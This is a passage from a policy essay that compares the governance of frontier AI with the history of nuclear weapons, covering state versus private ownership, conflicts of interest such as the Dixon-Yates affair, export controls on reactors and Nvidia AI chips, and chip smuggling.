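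AI has had no event like Hiroshima, and Panda thinks it may never have one, because AI could spread gradually, as electricity did. Governments would then have no obvious moment to act.

### If only states built frontier AI

One way to separate profit from these other differences is to imagine that state laboratories build all frontier AI. The technology is the same, but the laboratories have no shareholders or customers, and no official owns a stake in them. The difficulties in governing AI that would disappear in that world are the ones due to profit.

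State ownership would change safety at home the most. A state laboratory would lose no sales by delaying a release, wouldn't need rapid growth to pay its computing bills, and couldn't fund a super PAC to defeat a testing law. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hope for something like this from public ownership. They point out that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate development of AI, and argue that the market then co-opted them. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, regard governing AI at home as harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, profit does the most damage to the kind of governance that is needed most.

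Much would stay the same, though. Nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model thoroughly. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February, more than 60 specialists gathered, and participants described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes it hard to certify a model as safe in general. States would also keep racing each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists national advantage as one reason for government projects to deploy quickly.

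State ownership would also create a problem, because the same government would both develop AI and inspect it. Fining a state laboratory, unlike fining a company, only moves public money from one part of government to another. Political ties would remain in another form, since the laboratory's director would depend on politicians for a budget and might hesitate to bring them bad news. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single government effort to build AI as capable as people, warns that such a project could damage national security if it were not cautious and secure enough.

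State laboratories would do somewhat less to limit the spread of AI. Companies would no longer publish frontier models to win users, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* rates companies as less secure than states. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that government control could greatly reduce the spread of the most dangerous systems, though it might also concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile.

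But states lose secrets too. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord studied the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium before it could use what the spies had learned, whereas someone who stole a model file would need only enough chips to run it.

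Ordinary businesses would also go on buying chips for smaller models. As algorithms improved, those chips could train systems that only state laboratories could have trained a few years earlier. How soon this happened would depend partly on money. At the same February meeting, investment in AI data centres was put at more than $400 billion, many times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Governments might not have spent that much without the prospect of commercial returns, in which case there would be fewer chips and algorithms would probably improve more slowly. So profit may explain much of how fast AI spreads, but it doesn't explain why a model is so hard to contain once it exists.

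Agreements between rivals would benefit the least, and might even become harder. Lobbying and trade secrets would no longer obstruct them, and each government would directly control the developers it was making promises about. But the United States and China would still fear that the other would cheat, and both would have more to hide. Barnett points out that states may keep inspectors out of military data centres and classified research programmes. That is a problem even if a state has no secret programme, because its rival needs to be able to check. Companies reveal a lot about their progress when they sell products, publish research and advertise for staff, and a secret laboratory would do little of that.

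Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, which gives some reason for hope. Those inspections covered state programmes, so state ownership doesn't rule out verification. There is also little reason to think that private ownership is what prevents verification of AI now.

### What governments could undo

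Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of superhuman AI. The paper lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement; ways of defeating the monitoring of chips |
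| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new and more efficient kinds of AI; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |

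These ratings fit the results of the thought experiment fairly well, since the hardest obstacles to remove come mostly from the technology. But they are one researcher's judgements about one policy, an internationally verified limit on the computing power used in training. They also don't separate companies from states. States' refusal of verification is in the same row as company influence, because a government can change its mind about either.

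A reversible obstacle can still do permanent damage. If lobbying delayed a chip-tracking law by five years, legislators could then overrule the companies quickly, but they couldn't easily find the chips sold in the meantime, and they couldn't erase researchers' knowledge of better algorithms. Barnett also expects company influence to increase society's dependence on AI and states' reluctance to accept verification, which are two other obstacles. So profit could matter a great deal even if it explains few of the obstacles directly, because it affects how long governments take to act.

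### The limits of a single history

No analogy can establish how much corporate ownership affects AI governance. Hatz reports Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and a similar caution from Zaidi and Dafoe that there is only one nuclear case. Nobody can rerun the 1940s with companies building bombs for sale, or the last decade with governments building the leading AI models. The two technologies also differ in many ways besides ownership, so the comparison alone can't show which difference is to blame when AI governance fails. A thought experiment in which state laboratories build AI avoids this problem only by assuming how those laboratories would behave.

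Private and partly private companies are central to frontier AI even in China, where the government has far more power over companies than Washington does. The Cairo Review describes Beijing as steering these companies rather than seizing them, since a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work.

The nuclear record may also make state control look better than it was. With only one history to examine, it is hard to tell good management from luck.

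## How far profit and politics were kept out of nuclear weapons

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project designed the bomb at Los Alamos but hired large industrial firms to produce the uranium and plutonium. After the war, Congress allowed those firms to own and sell very little.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the federal government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Private holders had to give up their title in return for compensation. Making an atomic weapon required the government's permission, and nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for producing their material. A company that found a better way to enrich uranium therefore couldn't charge others for using it, and had to report it to the government, normally within 60 days.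 The House of Representatives had voted for softer patent rules that didn't mention secrecy, but the strict version became law.

The Act also made almost all information on the subject secret unless the government cleared it for publication. Anyone who revealed this "restricted data" in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Congress gave these powers to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, who could have no other business or job while they served. To prevent insider dealing, it also barred people from profiting by claiming public land if they had learned from the bomb project that the land held uranium.

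Secrecy made the programme hard to oversee. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had to report to Congress every January and July, according to its first *Report to the Congress* (1947), but a joint committee of eighteen members held most of the congressional authority over it. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, discovered how few atomic weapons the country had when he took office. Even President Truman had assumed there were many more.

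Uranium mining stayed private. The commission could guarantee prices for ore, and in the early 1950s its prices set off a rush of prospecting in the American West. Mine owners saved money by leaving out ventilation. The miners, many of them Navajo, breathed radon gas, and hundreds eventually died of lung cancer as a result. The commission held that mine safety was not its job, and no federal limit on radon took effect until the late 1960s. The profit motive caused deaths, but the government was the customer and could have paid for ventilation.

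### Companies as contractors

The Act let the commission hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspections and followed its safety and security rules. This continued the wartime arrangement, in which the government repaid contractors' costs and usually added a fixed fee.

DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents. Senators had accused it in the 1930s of profiteering from the First World War, and its directors didn't want to face that charge again. Union Carbide received $75,000 a month for running a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, also for a nominal fee, but the government agreed to build it a nuclear research laboratory near its headquarters in New York State. The company later became one of the two leading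 American sellers of power reactors, so the experience was probably worth much more to it than a fee.

A contractor on these terms earned nothing extra by finding more customers. It also saved nothing by skipping precautions, because the government repaid their cost. A frontier AI company, by contrast, pays for its own tests and loses sales while it runs them. The contractors still hurried, because the government wanted bombs quickly.

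### The attempt at international control

In 1946 the United States also proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The senior diplomat Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, with a board of five consultants under Lilienthal. The committee had looked for people of "varied background", according to the text of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* published by Famous Trials. Three of the five were executives at New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric, but the consultants still recommended taking dangerous work away from both companies and nations.

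*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that could make bomb material. Nations and companies could do safer work under licence. Its consultants doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because a plant that made fuel for power stations might also make material for weapons. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, an inspector who found one run by anyone else would know at once that something was wrong.

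Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities. He also wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards.

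Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), describes disputes over inspection, the veto and the order of the steps. The order mattered because the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that the bargain in the original report was unequal, because nations would hand over their raw materials, while the Americans would reveal their factories and weapons at "some indeterminate time", if Congress agreed. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, emphasises that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

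Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had stopped its own weapons programme. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. The negotiators gave up in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also blame concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics for the failure, according to Hatz's review.

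Mining interests are not on that list, but some historians suspect that they affected the plan's terms. Baruch's adviser Fred Searls, listed as associate US representative by the United Nations (1946), had worked for the Newmont Mining Corporation since 1925 and became its president in 1947, according to the Mining and Minerals Education Foundation's *Fred Searls, Jr*. In *American Prometheus* (2005), their biography of Robert Oppenheimer, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin connect Newmont's interest in uranium with opposition to an international takeover of private mines. A Newmont metallurgist, McQuiston, also organised the US Atomic Energy Commission's raw materials division and its uranium buying between 1948 and 1952, according to his oral history, *Metallurgist for Newmont Mining Corporation and U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1934-1982* (1989).

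The terms on mines changed less than this suggests. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* already allowed the authority to control mines through "effective leasing arrangements" instead of owning them, although Los Alamos National Laboratory summarises the original proposal as international ownership and control of all uranium and thorium mining. Baruch's team preferred the word "dominion", under which a mine could stay in private hands while the authority controlled its output. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported that by July the Americans had made "effective dominion over all fissionable materials" their central principle.

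Flexibility had practical reasons. Uranium occurs in South African gold ore, for instance, so owning every source would have meant owning gold mines. Searls had a possible motive, but nobody has shown that Newmont's interests caused the change in wording, so the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The wording probably made no difference to the outcome, since the Soviet Union objected to much more than the terms for mines.

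### Private reactors and a regulator with two jobs

In 1954 the U.S. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that companies could own power reactors under licence and patent inventions for civil use. The changes also made reactor exports possible. The government kept control of weapons, and it controlled the ownership of reactor fuel until another law ended that control in 1964, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

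Companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. In a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million more from the government. The act limited everyone's combined liability to $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

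The liability cap weakened one incentive for reactor owners to be careful, because they would not have to pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe. Its supporters could answer that without the cap, a bankrupt utility might have paid victims even less. Either way, Congress had decided that the industry would not exist if it had to bear its own risks.

The commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In June 1956 its safety advisers wrote that they couldn't be sure a reactor planned near Detroit, Fermi 1, would be safe for the public. The commission withheld their letter and approved construction two months later. One commissioner disagreed and told Congress, which then used the Price-Anderson Act to make the advisers' reports public. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, although little radioactivity escaped.

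The Atomic Energy Commission owned no shares in the Fermi 1 reactor, but it regulated leniently because it wanted the new industry to succeed. By the early 1970s some of its own researchers were questioning whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving civil regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to another agency. Weapons plants still had no outside regulator, and the agency that ran them also supervised their safety.

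### The Dixon-Yates affair

The best-documented conflict of interest in the nuclear programme concerned its electricity supply. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961).

Enriching uranium took enormous amounts of power, much of which the commission bought from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public utility. President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build more of the country's power stations. In 1953 his budget director, Joseph Dodge, cut the money for a new TVA plant that would have served Memphis. Dodge suggested that the commission buy private power instead, which would free some of TVA's supply for Memphis. The commission was reluctant because private power would cost more and might arrive late.

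To help with the negotiations, the Budget Bureau turned to Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of First Boston, a large investment bank. He had already studied TVA's finances for the bureau as an unpaid, part-time consultant. The bank still paid him a salary and a bonus that depended on the business he brought in. In January 1954 he began working with Edgar Dixon, the head of a southern utility company. Eugene Yates, from another utility, soon joined Dixon. Wenzell worked mainly on the interest rate at which the utilities could borrow money for the plant, which would affect the price the government paid for power.

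Dixon asked Wenzell, as a personal favour, to find out what rate First Boston would expect. Wenzell asked his colleagues and put their answer in a letter on the bank's stationery, and the two utilities based their offer on it. Government analysts found that the plant would cost over $7 million a year more than TVA's. Wenzell, still working for the government, then helped the utilities edit a reply to that analysis, which they never sent.

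Several people saw the danger. Dixon's lawyer pointed out in February that the utilities would probably want First Boston to raise the money. The bank's own lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the government immediately and in writing. A colleague at the Budget Bureau thought he was "working both sides of the street". But Rowland Hughes, the official who had brought Wenzell in, thought the problem was being exaggerated. Wenzell never resigned, but he stopped working for the bureau in early April. On April 12, the utilities submitted a second offer. The same day, Wenzell attended a meeting as a First Boston executive where the utilities asked the bank to plan the financing. First Boston was to take 60% of the fee, and another bank, Lehman Brothers, the rest.

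The government signed the contract that November. Democrats were already attacking it as a blow to TVA. TIME recounts that Senate investigators learned of Wenzell's role only late in the debate. A senator denounced the arrangement in February 1955, and First Boston announced the next day that it would take no fee. Eisenhower cancelled the contract in July, after Memphis decided to build its own plant. The utilities' joint company sued for its costs and won nearly $1.9 million in a lower court. The government argued that Wenzell's conflict of interest had made the contract unenforceable.

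The Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. It applied a law that Congress first passed in 1863 after finding corruption in the purchase of Civil War supplies. The majority held that the law also covered "conduct that tempts dishonor", so someone could break it without acting corruptly or causing the government a loss. Wenzell's superiors knew about his position but had no power to exempt him, whereas officials today can sometimes get an ethics waiver.

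Wenzell also shared the administration's views on private power. The majority thought this meant his conflict of interest could do more harm, because an administration gives more responsibility to people who agree with it. The same reasoning would apply to an official who invests in AI and sincerely opposes regulating it.

Justice Harlan, writing for the dissenters, objected that First Boston had no formal or informal agreement with the utilities while Wenzell worked for the government. He thought the majority's rule was too vague for non-lawyers, since the majority described the bank's chances as both a "substantial probability" and a "substantial possibility". The Supreme Court didn't find that the government had got a bad deal.

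The ruling shows that the courts could undo a contract tainted by a conflict of interest, but discovering the conflict was harder. The commission signed the contract without knowing what Wenzell had done for the utilities, and his role might never have become public without a partisan fight over electricity.

### Missiles, test bans and the weapons laboratories

The 1946 Act covered bombs and the material inside them. It left the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried the bombs to ordinary defence companies, and these delivery systems cost far more than the bombs did. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. About 7% of that paid for building the bombs and warheads, while more than half went on delivery systems.

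Missile makers therefore had a large stake in how many missiles officials thought the country needed. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a vice president of the company that built the Atlas missile, went with Senator Stuart Symington, his former boss, to tell the head of the CIA that the agency was underestimating the Soviet missile force. Symington and other Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, made the supposed Soviet lead, or "missile gap," a political issue. By September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Lanphier had a commercial motive, but Air Force intelligence shared his fears, so his lobbying may have changed little.

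Companies that build nuclear missiles still lobby the government. William Hartung of the Center for International Policy reported in 2021 that eleven contractors working on the Minuteman missile's replacement had spent about $119 million on lobbying in two years and employed some 410 lobbyists. Those totals cover all the companies' interests, from fighter aircraft to taxes. Northrop Grumman won the $13.3 billion development contract in 2020 without competition, because Boeing had withdrawn. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the whole programme to about $141 billion, 81% above its previous estimate, and decided to go ahead. The Air Force and politicians from states with missile bases also wanted the missile, and the lobbying totals don't show how much the companies' influence mattered compared with theirs.

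Some of the most effective opponents of test bans came from weapons laboratories that a university ran without making a profit. For most of the Cold War, the University of California ran both of the laboratories that designed American warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore. In June 1957, Edward Teller and two other physicists told Eisenhower that several more years of testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower suspended tests the following year anyway. A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests, and the United States conducted most of its 1,054 tests after that.

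In 1978 the directors of both laboratories urged President Carter not to pursue a complete ban on nuclear tests. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later took credit for changing Carter's mind, although the military chiefs also opposed a ban. President Clinton sought a ban in the 1990s and offered the laboratories a programme, costing about $4.5 billion a year, to maintain warheads without test explosions. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. The laboratories' scientists believed in their work, but their jobs and budgets also depended on it.

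Los Alamos is a rare case where the profit motive changed while the technology stayed the same. After safety and security lapses under the university, the government transferred the laboratory in 2006 to a for-profit partnership between the university and several companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel. The fee the operator could earn each year rose from about $8 million to more than $70 million. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground storage site, which stayed closed for nearly three years. The government cut the partnership's fee for that year by about 90%, and in 2018 a nonprofit group took over. The laboratory had serious failures under both the university and the partnership, but the larger fee gave the government an effective way to punish the 2014 failure.

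### Failures without a profit motive

The Soviet Union had no private contractors, yet from the late 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, and more than half were Soviet. Each country feared falling behind the other, and within each country military services and weapons designers competed for money. Political ties mattered in the Soviet Union too. The missile designer Vladimir Chelomey employed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son, and Chelomey's organisation grew quickly until Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

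State control didn't make the work safe either. In December 1949, when General Electric was running Hanford for a nominal fee, the plant's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a single night, in an experiment to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station, released fewer than 30. People living downwind learned of the Hanford release in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of old records. Hanford still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, many of which have leaked.

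Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium works, was worse. From 1949 its managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream drank from. In 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling failed, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. The Soviet government didn't admit to the explosion until 1989. The CIA had reports of it within a few years but kept them secret until 1977. Pressure to economise also affected Soviet civil reactors. Trager notes that the designers of the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety.

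Secrecy let officials on both sides ignore harm to people who didn't know about it and so couldn't object. An AI company can do the same by hiding test results, but a government can also make disclosure a crime.

The number of warheads has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. American missile companies were making profits and lobbying throughout the decline, but this didn't prevent deep cuts. The Soviet Union had also built up its arsenal without private profit. The 1946 Act limited profit without abolishing it, and its clearest achievement was to stop American companies from selling bombs to whoever would pay. Frontier AI companies face no comparable ban, and they earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models as widely as they can.

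## Selling reactors and selling AI chips abroad

American companies could never sell bombs, but from the mid-1950s they and their foreign rivals could sell reactors abroad. Uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium, so a civil sale could also help a weapons programme. AI chips pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a customer service model or one that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Companies have wanted to export both reactors and chips, and governments have wanted to control those exports.

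### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share civil nuclear technology with other countries. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States published previously secret reactor research, trained foreign engineers and helped dozens of countries obtain small research reactors. The proposal also led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes the main purpose of such aid as discouraging weapons programmes, since a great power that supplies the technology can influence how the buyer uses it.

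Controls on reactor exports didn't always work. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured the right to send inspectors. India then built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, with some help from an American engineering firm. In May 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in an underground test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

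Canada made no profit on CIRUS and paid for much of the reactor from its foreign aid budget. But it also hoped to sell India larger reactors for power stations, and later did.

### How the sellers agreed to limit themselves

India's test alarmed the exporting countries. In April 1975 seven of them met in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By January 1976 they had agreed to sell listed nuclear goods only to buyers who accepted IAEA inspection of those goods and promised not to use them for explosives. They also agreed to show "restraint" in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). France and West Germany had resisted a complete ban on such sales because both had customers for the plants.

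West Germany signed its deal with Brazil in June 1975, two months after the first London meeting. It agreed to supply up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment technology and a reprocessing plant. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but the US government wouldn't let it offer enrichment or reprocessing, which gave the German bid an advantage. The US government objected strongly to the deal. West Germany kept the contract, with IAEA inspections, but announced in 1977 that it would approve no more exports of reprocessing plants. Brazil ran short of money and finished only one of the German reactors, which started up in 2000. The German enrichment method never became practical. Brazil's navy enriched uranium with centrifuges in a separate, secret programme, but the country never built a bomb.

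France gave up a similar sale. In October 1974 a French company contracted to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. The United States pressured both countries, and Henry Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it dropped the plan. France withdrew in 1978, after the company had handed over most of the designs.

Pakistan got its bomb using stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought from European companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, and he returned home at the end of 1975 with the designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts from several European countries, including vacuum valves from Switzerland and electrical inverters from Britain. A Dutch company delivered thousands of hardened steel tubes even though its government had asked it not to. Many of these parts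 had ordinary industrial uses and weren't on any export control list. Britain tightened its rules on inverters in 1978, after the first shipments had left. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and his network lasted until 2003, when American and European authorities seized a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

These purchases are the clearest case of profit weakening nuclear controls. The companies earned money from each order, and many had no legal duty to ask what the order was for.

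### Measuring the effect of competition and civil aid

Gheorghe tests whether competition between nuclear suppliers helps countries get the bomb. A buyer with several possible suppliers can demand a lower price, a bigger reactor or looser conditions on use. A supplier that insists on inspections risks losing the contract to one that doesn't. The great powers can stop this competition by forming a cartel with common rules, but only if they aren't too hostile to cooperate.

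Gheorghe tested the theory by using sources in eight languages, including documents from twenty archives, to identify who had supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when superpower rivalry was intense and no cartel existed. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, when the superpowers were working together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave its weapons up.

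The pattern fits the theory, but ten countries is a small sample, and other things changed around 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, and several of the countries most determined to have a bomb already had one. Competition among sellers also can't explain the first of the seven, the United States, which had no one to buy a weapons programme from. Gheorghe also gives detailed histories of India, South Korea and Romania, which help show how competition worked in practice.

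If the theory is right, the profit motive alone didn't decide how far nuclear technology spread. Sellers wanted business in all three periods, but governments didn't always restrain them. Gheorghe assumes that companies needed official permission to export, and so treats governments as the sellers. That assumption fits reactors better than it fits the parts Khan bought.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries. He found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The main difficulty is that the ambition to build a bomb may explain the agreements, since a government that secretly wants one has a good reason to seek civil help. Agreements also vary greatly in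 importance, from training courses to whole reactors.

Nicholas Miller reached a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller accepts that a civil programme gives a country useful skills, but argues that it also draws foreign attention and gives other countries something to cut off, such as fuel. The disagreement matters for AI chips because Nvidia's supporters also argue that selling to a rival gives the seller power over it.

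Research on why governments supplied nuclear technology gives profit a fairly small role. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann), which covers agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, finds that the evidence favours strategic motives such as strengthening allies. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) similarly links transfers of the most sensitive technology to the supplier's strategic position. But commerce and strategy can be hard to separate. A summary of Fuhrmann's later book by the Rising Powers Initiative lists favourable access to oil among the suppliers' aims, and its cases include French and Italian nuclear exports to Iraq.

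### American limits on AI chips

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, began restricting AI chip sales to China. It blocked chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly but computed just as fast. A year later, the bureau restricted those versions too by adopting a stricter measure of processing power, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limit. All of this was legal, but Nvidia's engineers were working to sell China the most useful chip that the rules allowed.

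In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model files. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments.

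The administration also reversed itself on the H20, halting sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

In December 2025, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. This time the government's share of the sales was 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, told members of Congress that Trump had first asked for 50% and that Huang had offered 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

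Collecting the money was awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Representative Gregory Meeks says Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told investigators that he saw no legal basis for paying the government directly, and that the administration then devised a tariff instead (The Intellectualist, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). The chips are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia could import them into the United States, pay a 25% tariff and then ship them to China.

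In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 applications case by case. From December to May it approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent received permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licences. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

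Few of the chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing didn't want them. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

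That month Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. By December 3 he was chief executive again and testifying to the Senate.

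The latest rule took effect on November 19. It covers data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, which earlier controls had largely missed. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide these companies with more computing power than about 760 H200 chips can supply. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. But the rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for controlling exports of AI model files, according to Morrison Foerster.

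### Nvidia's case, and the reply

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign led by Teter, Nvidia's lawyer. CBS's sources said he spoke to officials several times a day. The officials included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences.

Nvidia mainly argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. AI developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and money. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers will switch if they can't buy its chips, and that their purchases will then help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers improve. Lutnick made a similar case in 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Huang argues in his written testimony to the Senate,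 *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served if the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should always get the best chips first.

Critics reply that China will try to end its dependence soon. The Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories could use each imported chip for years. Dependence gives Washington power only if it is willing to cut off supplies, and Nvidia would have good reason to lobby against that.

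The chips waiting in Hong Kong are good evidence for the critics' first point. Nvidia can answer that American restrictions drove Beijing to this position, and they probably sped it up, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls. Because of Beijing's refusals, the approvals probably strengthened Chinese AI much less than the critics feared.

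### Smuggling

Some banned chips reach China anyway. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with a fake brand name. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would allow H200 sales. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

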